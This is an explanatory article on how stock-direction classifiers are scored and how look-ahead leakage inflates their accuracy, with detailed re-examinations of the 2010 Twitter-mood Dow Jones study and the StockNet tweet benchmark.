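# Evaluating stock-direction classifiers: time splits, look-ahead leakage and what accuracy above 50% shows

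## How a stock-direction classifier is built and scored

A stock-direction classifier is a program that reads text, such as a news headline or a batch of tweets, and predicts whether a share price or market index will rise or fall over a stated period, usually the next day or week. Researchers in finance and computer science have built them for more than fifteen years. Some want a trading signal, while others use the task to measure how well a program understands text, since the correct answers can be taken from market prices without human labelling.

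Published accuracies for stock-direction classifiers range from just above 50% to over 80%. A coin toss averages 50%, so a reliable 80% would be very profitable. It would also contradict the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect all available information. Much of the spread comes from how researchers tested their models. An invented headline can show the choices involved.

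### From headline to label

At 4:45 p.m. New York time on a Tuesday, 45 minutes after regular trading ended, a news agency publishes the headline "Halden Tools raises full-year profit forecast".

| New York time | Halden share price (US dollars) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:00 p.m. | 50.00 | Regular trading closes |
| Tuesday, 4:45 p.m. | none | The headline comes out |
| Wednesday, 9:30 a.m. | 52.00 | Trading opens |
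| Wednesday, 4:00 p.m. | 51.50 | Trading closes |
| Thursday, 9:30 a.m. | 52.26 | Trading opens |

Some venues trade shares in the evening, but volume is low, so researchers usually treat Wednesday's opening price as the first at which anyone could trade on the news. The shares have jumped 4% by then, so a trader who buys at the open misses that gain.

The horizon is the period over which the researcher measures the return. If a stock opens at 52.00 one trading day and 52.26 the next, its return over a one-day horizon, from open to open, is 52.26 / 52.00 − 1, or +0.5%. The classifier has to predict the direction label, which comes from the sign of that return and is "up" in this example.

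The label depends on the window. From Wednesday's open to Wednesday's close the shares fell 1.0%, so the label is "down". From Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close they rose 3.0%, but nobody could have read the headline and then bought at Tuesday's close. Published rules differ. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) pairs a headline that appears between 4 p.m. and 6 a.m. with a purchase at the next open and a sale at that day's close. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (Xue, Guesmi and colleagues, 2026) moves any article from the last 30 minutes of trading to the next session. For after-hours news, its appendix gives an open-to-open return, but the body of the paper describes the window as close to next open. For Halden, that window would capture only the 4% jump, and earning it would require buying at Tuesday's close, before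 the headline appeared.

There is also the question of what to compare the return with. A raw return is simply the change in the share's price. A market-adjusted return subtracts the return of a benchmark index over the same period:

$$AR = r_{\text{share}} - r_{\text{market}}$$

If the index rose 0.8% between the two opens, Halden's adjusted return is 0.5% − 0.8% = −0.3%, and the label flips to "down". The raw label shows whether buying the stock made money, but the adjusted label better indicates whether the news was good for Halden because it removes the market-wide part of the move.

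### From headline to prediction

A classifier needs numerical input, so the first step is to convert the text into numbers, most simply by counting words. A model such as logistic regression then gives each word a weight, adds the weights to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability of a rise, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose "raises" adds 0.30, "forecast" adds 0.04 and "profit" subtracts 0.10. The total is 0.24, which gives a probability of 56%, and since that exceeds one half, the model predicts "up". This prediction is correct under the raw label but wrong under the market-adjusted label. Larger language models replace the word counts with richer numerical summaries of the sentence, or answer whether the headline is good news, but their output is scored against the same label.

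Researchers divide their data into three parts. The model learns its weights from the training data. The researcher uses the validation data to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide how many words to count. The published score comes from the test data, which the researcher should use only once, at the end. Someone who tries twenty versions on the test data and reports the best has used them as a second validation set, and the score will overstate the model's accuracy.

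### Three ways to divide ten dates

The table shows ten trading days under three schemes. T marks a training day, X marks a test day, and a dash marks a day the researcher discards. For brevity, the table leaves out validation days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | T | X | T | T | X | T | T | T | X | T |
| Chronological split | T | T | T | T | T | T | – | X | X | X |
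| Walk-forward, round 1 | T | T | T | – | X | X | | | | |
| Walk-forward, round 2 | T | T | T | T | T | – | X | X | | |
| Walk-forward, round 3 | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | – | X | X |

A random split ignores dates. The model in the first row predicts day 2 after training on seven other days, six of which came later. Gui (2024), in *Machine learning in weekly movement prediction*, gives a similar example, in which shuffling puts days 7, 8 and 9 in the training set and earlier days in the test set.

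In a chronological split, every test case is later than every training case. A walk-forward test repeats this split by training on the past, testing on the next period, then moving forward and training again. The version in the table keeps all the old data, which Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call an expanding window. A rolling window drops the oldest days to keep the training set the same size. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a full-scale example of a rolling window, each round trains on 500 trading days, uses the next 60 to choose between models, discards 20 and tests on 125. Four rounds give 500 consecutive test days.

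Days just before the test are left out of training because labels take time to arrive. A headline from the evening of day 7 gets its label at the open of day 9, when a trader would act on a headline from the evening of day 8. That is too late to retrain the model. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) gives the general rule that, with a horizon of H days, training has to stop H days before the test begins, even in a walk-forward test. Purging removes the training cases whose label period touches the test period, and an embargo adds a further gap between training and test. The protocol in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) excludes a window at least as long as the horizon and fixes its length before the evaluation starts.

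Li showed that training only on the past limits how much data can be used for training and testing. The share of the data in the smallest training set plus the share that is ever tested cannot exceed 100%, minus the share left out as a gap. The chronological split above trains on 60% and tests on 30%, while the walk-forward test trains on 30% in its first round and tests on 60% overall. Both add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% is the one-day gap. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data in turn and trains on the rest, reaches 180% (80% plus 100%) because its training sets include data from after the examples being tested.

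Hewamalage and colleagues accept shuffling for models that predict a series only from its own recent values, provided the model's errors show no pattern. A news classifier differs because it uses outside text and its neighbouring cases often concern the same event.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the model has now predicted 100 test headlines, with these results:

| | Predicted up | Predicted down | Total |
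|---|---|---|---|
| Price rose | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| Price fell | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, (39 + 19) / 100 = 58%. The base rate is the share of test cases in the more common class, which is also the accuracy of always predicting that class. Here it is 60%, two percentage points higher than the model's accuracy.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rates on each class. The model correctly predicted 39 of 60 rises (65%) and 19 of 40 falls (47.5%), so its balanced accuracy is 56.25%. A program that always predicted "up" would score 100% on rises and 0% on falls, an average of 50%.

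The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table. Write TP for correct "up" calls (true positives), TN for correct "down" calls (true negatives), FP for "up" calls on prices that fell and FN for "down" calls on prices that rose. The four totals at the edges of the table go under the square root:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{up calls} \times \text{rises} \times \text{down calls} \times \text{falls}}}$$

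For the table, the MCC is (39 × 19 − 21 × 21) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40) = 300 / 2400 = 0.125. The MCC is an ordinary correlation between predictions and outcomes, and it runs from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to 1, when every prediction is right. If the model had made its 60 "up" predictions at random, about 36 of them would have been correct. It got 39 right, and the MCC is positive because of those three extra correct predictions.

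The MCC formula gives 0/0 for a program that always predicts "up". Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a small number and let that number approach 0. The MCC then tends to 0, which is also the average score of a coin toss. The invented model therefore has a higher MCC than "always up", because its predictions carry a little information, but too little to match the accuracy of "always up".

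When rises and falls are equally common and the model predicts them equally often, the MCC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 55% accuracy gives an MCC of 0.10. That conversion fails for lopsided data. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) give a formula for how the MCC depends on the mix of cases. If the hit rates stay at 65% and 47.5% but nine cases in ten are rises, the MCC drops from 0.125 to about 0.08, while balanced accuracy does not change. Comparing MCCs across datasets therefore needs care.

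### How the future gets in

All these scores assume that the model knew only what a trader could have known. Leakage is any route by which information unavailable at prediction time reaches the model or the choice of test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe it as a spurious link between inputs and answer that the handling of the data has created. The link disappears in real use, and so does the accuracy that rested on it. For stock-direction classifiers the main routes are these:

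- Wrong timestamps: the data date a story before readers could see it, or start the return before they could trade.
- Full-sample scaling: the researcher standardises the inputs with averages that include the test period.
- Shuffled dates: the model trains on days that come after the test day.
- Overlapping labels: neighbouring training and test cases have return periods that share some of the same days.
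- Choosing cases by their outcome: the researcher keeps or drops a case after seeing how the price moved.
- Pretrained models: a language model has already read later text about the event.

Some look-ahead leaks are easy to miss in text. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, point out that people discuss an earnings announcement for two or three days, and that the later posts describe how the market reacted. Some posts state the outcome directly, such as one reporting that a share surged into the close. If such a post is dated before the move it reports, the classifier can get the answer from the text without forecasting it.

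Selecting cases by outcome is also a problem, even though the model never sees anything it should not. On Tuesday evening, nobody knows whether Halden is about to move by 0.1% or by 5%, so no trader could have assembled a test set without the small moves in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan count the removal of borderline cases as leakage for a related reason: the remaining cases no longer represent the population the claim is about.

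Splitting the data chronologically does not prevent all look-ahead leakage. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) extends the warning about shuffled data to preprocessing, input construction, tuning and model choice. For example, if a researcher scales ten years of data together before splitting them by date, the scaled values for the first year depend partly on data from the last.

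Pretrained models add a second date to check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, distinguish the cutoff for the data that go into a forecast from the training cutoff, which is the date of the latest data in the model's training set. A model given only Tuesday's headline can still have been trained on Thursday's report of how the shares moved. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls future information in the inputs feature leakage and future information learned in training parametric leakage. Cleaning the dataset does not remove parametric leakage, the survey notes, because the information is in the model's weights. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) traces the problem to articles written after the event, which the model learns from along with the original news.

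Look-ahead bias is the change in measured performance that comes from using information dated after the forecast. Chen and colleagues insist on separating this from exposure, which means that the model trained on later data. Dates are enough to establish exposure, but finding out whether it raised the model's score, and by how much, requires a comparison with a model that lacked the later data.

### Why returns are a hard test

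In most text classification, the text itself contains the answer. Two people who read the same film review will nearly always agree on whether the critic liked the film. The label for the Halden headline comes from Thursday's opening price, which also depends on what investors had expected, other news and chance. The signal is weak, and *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) warns that learning algorithms find patterns in such data whether or not the patterns are real. Hewamalage and colleagues describe stock prices as close to a random walk, a series in which each step is unpredictable noise. On a true random walk, a forecast can beat the simplest one, "no change", only by luck. A small leak can therefore account for most of a stock classifier's apparent skill, even if it would hardly matter in sorting film reviews.

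Cases from the same day are not independent tests either. If 200 headlines come out on a Tuesday evening and the market then falls 2%, most of their raw labels will be "down". A model that has learned which way the market went that day can get most of them right, whatever the headlines say. A random split lets it learn this by putting other headlines from the same evening in the training set. Market-adjusted labels remove the market-wide move but not the moves shared within an industry. With either kind of label, 200 headlines from one evening provide much less evidence than 200 from different weeks.

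The link between words and prices also changes over time. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a jobs report that beats expectations. Investors may welcome it as a sign of growth when inflation is falling, but the same report can push shares down when the economy is overheating, because it makes higher interest rates more likely. A model that learned to associate strong jobs reports with rising shares while inflation was falling will be wrong once the economy overheats. A chronological test that runs across the change will catch this error, as live trading would. A random split may hide it, because the model trains on examples from both periods.

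## Twitter mood and the Dow Jones: 13 correct days out of 15

Bollen, Mao and Zeng's *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* came out as a preprint in October 2010. Its abstract reports 87.6% accuracy in predicting whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, would close higher or lower than the day before. The press covered the result widely, and a London firm launched a hedge fund to trade on it. Lachanski and Pav, who re-tested the findings in *Shy of the Character Limit* (2017), reported that Google Scholar listed 2,514 works citing the paper by April 2017.

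The authors split their data chronologically, but the test lasted only 15 trading days, and they tried eight sets of inputs on it.

### From tweets to a daily mood

Bollen and colleagues hypothesized that the general mood of the public affects how people invest. They started with 9,853,498 tweets that about 2.7 million people posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept those in which people described their own state, searching for phrases such as "I feel", "I'm" and "makes me", and dropped tweets with web links to avoid spam. The tweets did not have to mention shares. Lachanski and Pav later read 3,000 tweets selected using the same phrases and found no ticker symbols or anything else relevant to a company's value.

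Two programs turned each day's tweets into scores. OpinionFinder, an existing package, supplied lists of 2,718 positive and 4,912 negative words, and the day's score was the ratio of positive to negative tweets. The second program, GPOMS, was built for the study from a psychological questionnaire with 72 mood words. This list was expanded to 964 terms using data on which words occur together on web pages. GPOMS scored each day on six moods: Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. Together, the two programs produced seven daily series.

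Two events in November 2008 served as a check on the mood scores. The Calm score dropped the day before the presidential election, and the Happy score jumped on Thanksgiving. This suggests that the scores reflect something about public mood, but it is not evidence that mood changes before share prices do.

### Forty-nine tests of mood against the Dow

To find out whether mood came first, the authors used a Granger-causality test, which asks whether the past values of one series help to predict another. The test compares two equations for the change in the Dow on day *t*, written *D<sub>t</sub>*:

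$$L_1:\; D_t = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i D_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$L_2:\; D_t = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i D_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i X_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

The first equation uses only the Dow's own changes over the past *n* days. The second adds a mood score, *X*, for the same days. If mood has no predictive value, all the γ terms are zero. The p-value is the probability that, in that case, adding mood would improve the fit at least as much as it did.

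Bollen and colleagues ran the test on data from 28 February to 3 November 2008, ending there to exclude the public reaction to the election and Thanksgiving. They tested each of the seven mood series with *n* from one to seven days and marked the seven of the 49 p-values that were below 0.1. Five were for Calm, at two to six days (0.013, 0.022, 0.030, 0.036 and 0.065). The other two were for OpinionFinder at one day (0.085) and Happy at six days (0.081).

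If none of the series had any predictive value, about 4.9 of the 49 tests would pass the 10% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.10 to about 0.002. No test in the table meets that threshold, since the smallest p-value is 0.013. The correction is stricter than necessary here because the tests overlap.

However, five of the seven low values are for one mood, and an anonymous commenter argued that random results ought to be scattered. The comment appeared under mathbabe's *Academic publishing versus retraction* (2015), a blog post about a critical letter that the journal had declined to publish. Another commenter replied that patterns in uncorrected p-values mean little.

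The five low p-values for Calm are closer to one result than to five, because the tests overlap. The three-day test contains the same mood scores as the two-day test, plus one more day, so p-values for the same mood tend to move together. All seven values for Alert are above 0.95, which independent tests would almost never produce. Lachanski and Pav, who are critics of the paper, reject a simple version of this explanation because it assumes that the Dow's daily changes were independent of one another, which was not true in 2008, but the tests still share data.

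The number of days used in the tests is also unclear. The stated period contains 174 trading days, but a footnote gives 64. There were exactly 64 trading days from 1 August to 30 October 2008, a shorter window for which the authors report an even lower p-value for Calm (0.009 at three days).

### Fifteen days in December

The accuracy figure comes from a separate experiment. Because the link between mood and prices might not be a straight line, the experiment used a self-organising fuzzy neural network, which can fit curved relationships and adds units as it learns. Its inputs were the Dow's closing values for the past three days and, in most versions, mood scores for the same days. It predicted the next close, and the direction label was the sign of the change from the previous close. The network was trained on data from 28 February to 28 November 2008 and tested on 1 to 19 December.

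| Inputs | Direction accuracy | Correct days out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Dow only | 73.3% | 11 |
| Dow, OpinionFinder | 73.3% | 11 |
| Dow, Calm | 86.7% | 13 |
| Dow, Calm, Alert | 60.0% | 9 |
| Dow, Calm, Sure | 46.7% | 7 |
| Dow, Calm, Vital | 60.0% | 9 |
| Dow, Calm, Kind | 73.3% | 11 |
| Dow, Calm, Happy | 80.0% | 12 |

The best version was right on 13 of 15 days, or 86.7%. The preprint's abstract has 87.6%, which doesn't match any whole number of days out of 15, so it is almost certainly 86.7% with two digits swapped. The journal version, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2011), has 86.7% in its abstract but still has 87.6% in its paragraph on statistical significance.

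How easily could a coin do as well? There are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses over 15 days. Of these, 105 have exactly 13 right, 15 have 14 right and one has all 15:

$$P(\text{13 or more}) = \frac{105 + 15 + 1}{32{,}768} = \frac{121}{32{,}768} \approx 0.37\%$$

Bollen and colleagues give 0.32%, the probability of getting exactly 13 of the 15 days right by chance. The usual test also counts scores of 14 and 15, because they would have been even stronger evidence.

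On its own, 0.37% is a small probability, but 15 days give only a rough estimate of accuracy. One more wrong answer would have cut the score by 6.7 percentage points, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 15 runs from about 60% to 98%. The same weakness recurs in later trading studies.

The 0.37% also applies to a single attempt, and the table has eight. If eight coins each made 15 guesses, the probability that at least one would get 13 or more right is

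$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{121}{32{,}768}\right)^{8} \approx 2.9\%$$

The eight versions share most of their inputs, so their results are not independent, and the correct figure lies somewhere between 0.37% and 2.9%. One could fairly argue that the Dow-and-Calm version needs no correction, because the Granger tests had already singled out Calm using data from before December. However, all eight versions were still tested on the same 15 days, with no separate validation data.

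A bigger difficulty is that the price-only model got 11 days right without using tweets, so the evidence for Twitter mood is the improvement from 11 to 13. The paper does not list the daily predictions, but the price-only model was wrong on four days and the Calm model on two, so they disagreed on at least two days. In the case most favourable to Calm, they disagreed on exactly two and Calm was right both times, which would happen by chance one time in four. If they disagreed on more days, the evidence is weaker. Adding a second mood to Calm lowered the score in all five versions tested, and one of them fell below 50%.

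"Twitter mood predicts the stock market" considers whether the result came from a lucky period. It estimates that the data contained about 10.9 periods as long as the test, and calculates a 3.4% probability that at least one would show such a score by chance. Using 0.37% instead of 0.32% as the probability for a single period raises this to 4.0%. The calculation accounts for the choice of period but not the choice of inputs. Accounting for both, and treating every combination as independent, raises the probability to about 28%. This is an upper estimate, again because the versions overlap.

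The paper's stated reason for choosing these weeks is that the Dow had stabilised after months of volatility and no unusual social or cultural events took place. A forecaster on 30 November could not have known either of those things. Lachanski and Pav agree that the weeks were calm by the standards of that autumn, but doubt that a result from them would carry over to other periods. They add that the quiet market also made the paper's second measure, the average percentage error in the predicted level of the index, look better, because a wrong prediction misses by less when the market moves less. That error fell from 1.94% to 1.83% when Calm was added to the inputs.

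### Two ways for later data to get in

The split was chronological, but critics found two places where the data processing may have used information from later dates, each affecting a different part of the paper.

The first is the way the authors put the mood scores on a common scale. For each day they subtracted the average of the surrounding days and divided by the standard deviation:

$$Z_t = \frac{X_t - \text{mean}(X_{t-k}, \ldots, X_{t+k})}{\text{standard deviation}(X_{t-k}, \ldots, X_{t+k})}$$

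The window covers *k* days before the date and *k* days after it. Suppose *k* is 1 and raw Calm is 50 on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Wednesday's score before the division is 50 − 50 = 0. Now suppose the Dow jumps on Thursday and people post calmer tweets in response, raising Thursday's Calm to 80. The three-day average becomes 60, and Wednesday's score before the division becomes 50 − 60 = −10. Wednesday's score now contains information about Thursday's market, even though Wednesday's raw Calm is still 50.

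Lachanski and Pav worked out how large this effect would be if mood only ever reacted to the same day's market. The correlation between a day's score and a Dow change up to *k* days later is then approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2 + \sigma^2}} \times \frac{1}{2k+1}$$

where β is the strength of the reaction and σ² is the variance of the noise in the mood score. With a strong reaction and a *k* of 4, this comes to about −0.11, although mood predicts nothing. Their simulations of a million days each gave similar values. The sign is negative, however, whereas Bollen and colleagues describe Calm and the Dow as moving in the same direction three days apart. The simplest form of the mechanism would therefore produce the reverse of the published effect, unless people were calmer on days when the Dow fell.

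This leak could affect the Granger tests. Bollen and colleagues do not state whether they ran those tests on raw or normalised scores, and they do not give the value of *k*, so nobody can calculate the size of any bias. The leak should not affect the 86.7% accuracy, because in the journal version they say that they used raw values in the neural-network test to avoid "in-sample" bias. The preprint lacks that statement.

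The second possible route for leakage is the scaling of the neural network's inputs. The authors rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest value in the data and dividing by the range. If they took the lowest and highest values from the whole period, including December, this was full-sample scaling. Lachanski and Pav credit this objection to an unpublished 2011 paper by Volodymyr Kuleshov and say that the size of the bias is unclear. It was probably zero for the Dow itself, because the index's highest close in the data came in May 2008 and its lowest on 20 November. Both dates fall inside the training period, so adding December would not have changed the scale. Scaling the mood scores could still have leaked a little information if any of them hit a new high or low in the test weeks.

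### The 2017 re-test

Several people had tried the idea on later data and failed to reproduce the result, but traders might have read the paper and eliminated the effect by trading on it. Lachanski and Pav therefore went back to 2008. They bought from Twitter all the tweets from 2007 and 2008 that matched the original search phrases and had no links. Users had since deleted some tweets, but Lachanski and Pav estimate that their collection covers 90% of the original one.

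Lachanski and Pav also extended the sample back to 19 July 2007, the earliest date from which every day had at least one matching tweet, which gave them 10,670,826 tweets. They say they chose this date before running any tests. Bollen and colleagues had started on 28 February 2008 without giving a reason. If that date happened to favour the hypothesis, the effect should weaken in the longer sample.

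They did not have GPOMS, so they built two calmness scores from lists of composed and anxious words. One counted these words in each tweet, and the other used a public sentiment-analysis package. The table gives the p-values from their Granger tests next to the published ones for Calm. "Original" covers 28 February to 3 November 2008, and "longer" starts in July 2007 and ends on the same date.

| Days of mood data | Published Calm, original | Word count, original | Word count, longer | Package, original | Package, longer |
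|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 | 0.327 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.381 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 | 0.069 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 | 0.107 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.277 |

In the original window, the word-count score is significant at the 10% level at every lag, so the re-test partly reproduced the 2010 finding. In the longer sample, neither score reaches that level at any lag. Lachanski and Pav read this as a sign of data snooping, which means searching through periods or methods until a result appears. They do not claim to know that this happened, and suggest it could have been inadvertent, since GPOMS had gone through many versions.

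Lachanski and Pav's new p-values are biased low, because they tried several ways of handling weekend tweets, which have no matching trading day, and reported the lowest p-value for each cell. That makes the failures in the longer sample more convincing and the successes in the original window less so. They also tested versions of the word-count score normalised with future days, as in the 2010 formula. In the original window these gave no p-value below 0.15, so the normalisation did not create a false effect in their data. In the longer sample two of the ten normalised results were below 10%, at 0.071 and 0.097. They were the only results below 10% among the 20 tests of all four versions of the score on that sample, and two is the number expected by chance.

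Lachanski and Pav then tested predictions on 40 later trading days, from 4 November to 31 December 2008. They used a linear model and a non-linear one, each with and without the word-count score.

| Model | Training data start | Correct days without mood | Correct days with mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2007 | 24 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Non-linear | July 2007 | 27 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Linear | February 2008 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
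| Non-linear | February 2008 | 20 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Adding mood made no statistically significant difference in any comparison. The best of the eight scores, 27 out of 40, came from a model that used no tweets. Random guessing would score at least that well only about 2% of the time, so by the reasoning used in 2010, this result would count as evidence that past prices predict the market's direction. It is more likely another chance result, the best of eight attempts.

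The re-test's largest limit is that Lachanski and Pav did not have the GPOMS algorithm. They chose their word-count score partly because its graph resembled the published one for Calm, but that resemblance does not show that GPOMS would also have failed in the longer sample. They could not match the number of tweets either. Bollen and colleagues report using 342,255 for the Granger tests without explaining how they selected them, whereas Lachanski and Pav found 787,715 with mood content in the same period. They say they had been writing to Bollen and colleagues since 2012 and had received no meaningful response.

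The longer sample is also an imperfect test. It adds months when Twitter had few users, which makes the daily averages noisier. It also adds months from before the recession that began in December 2007, and Lachanski and Pav cite research finding that the tone of newspaper columns predicted share prices mainly in recessions. They could not check whether the same held for tweets. The re-test is good evidence against an accuracy close to 87%, but its 40 days are too few to rule out a small edge. A model with a true accuracy of 55% would average 22 correct days, only two more than random guessing.

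### What 87% would have earned

Before the re-test, Steven Pav had simulated what the accuracy would be worth to a trader. A common measure of trading performance is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually per year. It rises with accuracy, because each extra correct call turns a loss into a gain. Pav found that a trader who called the Dow's direction correctly on 86.7% of days, year after year, would have a Sharpe ratio above eight. Michael Lachanski later calculated that it would still exceed five after realistic trading costs. Both doubt any claim of a ratio above three from a strategy that uses public data. The simulation shows that the network's accuracy is very unlikely to have lasted, but not that any of its 13 calls counted as correct was wrong.

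The London firm Derwent Capital Markets tried to trade on the idea. The Los Angeles Times' *Hedge fund to track Twitter to gauge stock market, report says* (2010) described plans for a £25 million fund whose model would track how often words such as "calm" appeared on Twitter. Bollen advised the firm, which aimed for returns of 15 to 20% a year, according to Institutional Investor's *Can Twitter Predict Stock Market Moves*. The fund opened on 1 July 2011. Bischoff (2011), in *Twitter storms financial industry, but best use may be as information tool*, reported that it gained 1.85% that month while the Dow fell 2.2%.

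Derwent liquidated the fund a month after launch, according to The Next Web's *That Twitter-based hedge fund?* (2012), which relayed a Financial Times report. The abstract of *Shy of the Character Limit* dates the closure to early 2012, but Lachanski and Pav note that the date is hard to establish because the fund shared a name with the business that followed it. The later business was a platform that sold Twitter signals to other traders. Derwent put it up for auction with a guide price of £5 million, and bids reached £120,000, according to Human (2013), in *Tech Talk*.

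Lachanski and Pav treat the closure as a sign that the 2010 accuracy was overstated, but it is weak evidence. Funds close for many reasons, and Derwent's founder, Paul Hawtin, said that hedge funds are hard to sell. The one good month does not support the paper either, because July 2011 had only 20 trading days, five more than the original test, and outsiders do not know what the fund held or how closely it followed the published method. If the Dow moves by 0.5% on a typical day, a fund that invested all its money each day and called the direction correctly 86.7% of the time would gain about 7% in 20 days before costs. Derwent's fund made 1.85%, but it may have invested only part of its money.

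## The StockNet tweet benchmark: dropped days, base rates and stocks that move together

The Twitter-mood study tested its network on one index over 15 days. *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices* (Xu and Cohen, 2018) describes a much larger test, using tweets about 88 US-listed stocks. Its neural network, StockNet, predicted the direction of the next close correctly in 58.23% of test cases, with an MCC of 0.081. Xu and Cohen published the data, and other teams have since used it as a benchmark, often called ACL18 after the conference where the paper appeared. New scores on it were still being published in October 2026.

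The 3,720 test cases listed in the paper come from only 64 trading days, and they leave out every day on which a stock hardly moved. The paper's scores also imply that one direction was correct in 57.44% of the cases, so a program that always predicted that direction would have had 57.44% accuracy.

### Two years of tweets, split by date

The 88 stocks are the ten largest companies in each of eight industries, plus all eight companies in a ninth, conglomerates. Xu and Cohen collected tweets containing the companies' ticker symbols, such as "$GOOG". To predict a stock's direction on a given day, StockNet uses the tweets and prices from a five-day window before that day. It converts each tweet into numbers, gives more weight to tweets that look informative, and combines the result with the prices. During training it also predicts the direction on earlier trading days in the window, and a setting,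 α, controls how much those extra predictions count.

The split is chronological:

| | Dates | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 January 2014 to 1 August 2015 | 20,339 |
| Validation | 1 August to 1 October 2015 | 2,555 |
| Test | 1 October 2015 to 1 January 2016 | 3,720 |

StockNet shuffles its training cases into batches, which is harmless because none of them come from the test period. Each label compares one trading day's closing price with the previous trading day's, after adjusting for dividends and share splits. Because each label covers a single day's price change, neighbouring labels do not overlap.

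The timing still makes prediction easier than it would be in real trading. The tweets run to the end of the day before the target day, but the return is measured from that previous day's close. As with the Halden headline, a tweet posted in the evening can help to predict an overnight jump that nobody could have profited from by acting on the tweet.

### Dropping the small moves

Xu and Cohen labeled a rise of more than 0.55% as "up" and a fall of 0.5% or more as "down". They removed everything in between, which was 38.72% of the candidate cases, because they wanted price changes that social media could plausibly explain. They chose the two thresholds to balance the classes, which hold 49.78% and 50.22% of the remaining 26,614 cases over the full two years.

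However, the rule selects cases by their outcome, so the score does not carry over to all trading days. Someone using StockNet would have to make predictions for the quiet days too, or find some way of forecasting which days will be quiet. If the model were right half the time on the dropped cases, its accuracy on all days would be

$$0.6128 \times 58.23\% + 0.3872 \times 50\% \approx 55.0\%$$

The true figure could be higher, since tweets may also help predict small moves. One reasonable defence of the rule is that a wrong call on a 0.1% move costs a trader very little. But the trader still pays to make the trade, and accuracy on large moves alone does not show whether the gains would cover those costs.

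### Accuracy without skill

Balancing the classes over two years does not balance them in the last three months. To see why this matters, suppose prices rise in a share *p* of the test cases and a model says "up" in a share *q* of them, without any regard to what will happen. It will correctly call a rise in *pq* of the cases and a fall in (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so its expected accuracy is

$$A_0 = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

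With *p* = 0.55 and *q* = 0.8, this gives 0.44 + 0.09 = 53%. The same formula can be written as

$$A_0 = 0.5 + 2(p - 0.5)(q - 0.5)$$

which makes it clear that a model without skill beats 50% whenever its calls lean the same way as the market.

A model usually learns this lean from its training data. Suppose 55% of its training cases were rises, so it predicts "up" 80% of the time. Without any skill, it will score 56% if rises make up 60% of the test period, and 47% if they make up 45%. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the change in the share of rises, and a chronological split does not prevent it.

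### 579 cases against 429

Xu and Cohen give the class balance for the whole dataset but not for the test period. The test set was probably unbalanced, because an accuracy of 58.23% on a balanced set requires an MCC of at least 0.165, and they report less than half of that.

The exact class balance can be worked out from the published figures. Every accuracy in the paper corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,008, such as 587 for 58.23%. The scores cannot all come from 3,720 cases, because one is 57.54%, and 2,140 correct answers out of 3,720 would give 57.53% while 2,141 would give 57.55%. A split of 579 cases in one class and 429 in the other reproduces the MCCs of all five versions of StockNet to six decimal places.

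The missing cases probably lacked tweets, since Xu and Cohen also required at least one tweet for each trading day in the window. With 88 stocks and 64 trading days, 5,632 cases are possible. The 3,720 cases are about two thirds of that total, roughly the share that the return thresholds alone would leave.

The base rate is therefore 579 / 1,008, or 57.44%. The number of times each model gave the commoner answer follows from the same arithmetic:

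| Model | Calls for the commoner class | Correct | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner class | 1,008 | 579 | 57.44% | 0 |
| StockNet, full version | 884 | 587 | 58.23% | 0.081 |
| StockNet, tweets only | 968 | 587 | 58.23% | 0.072 |
| StockNet, no extra daily predictions | 1,007 | 580 | 57.54% | 0.037 |
| StockNet, prices only | 795 | 554 | 54.96% | 0.016 |
| HAN, an earlier news model | 1,006 | 581 | 57.64% | 0.052 |
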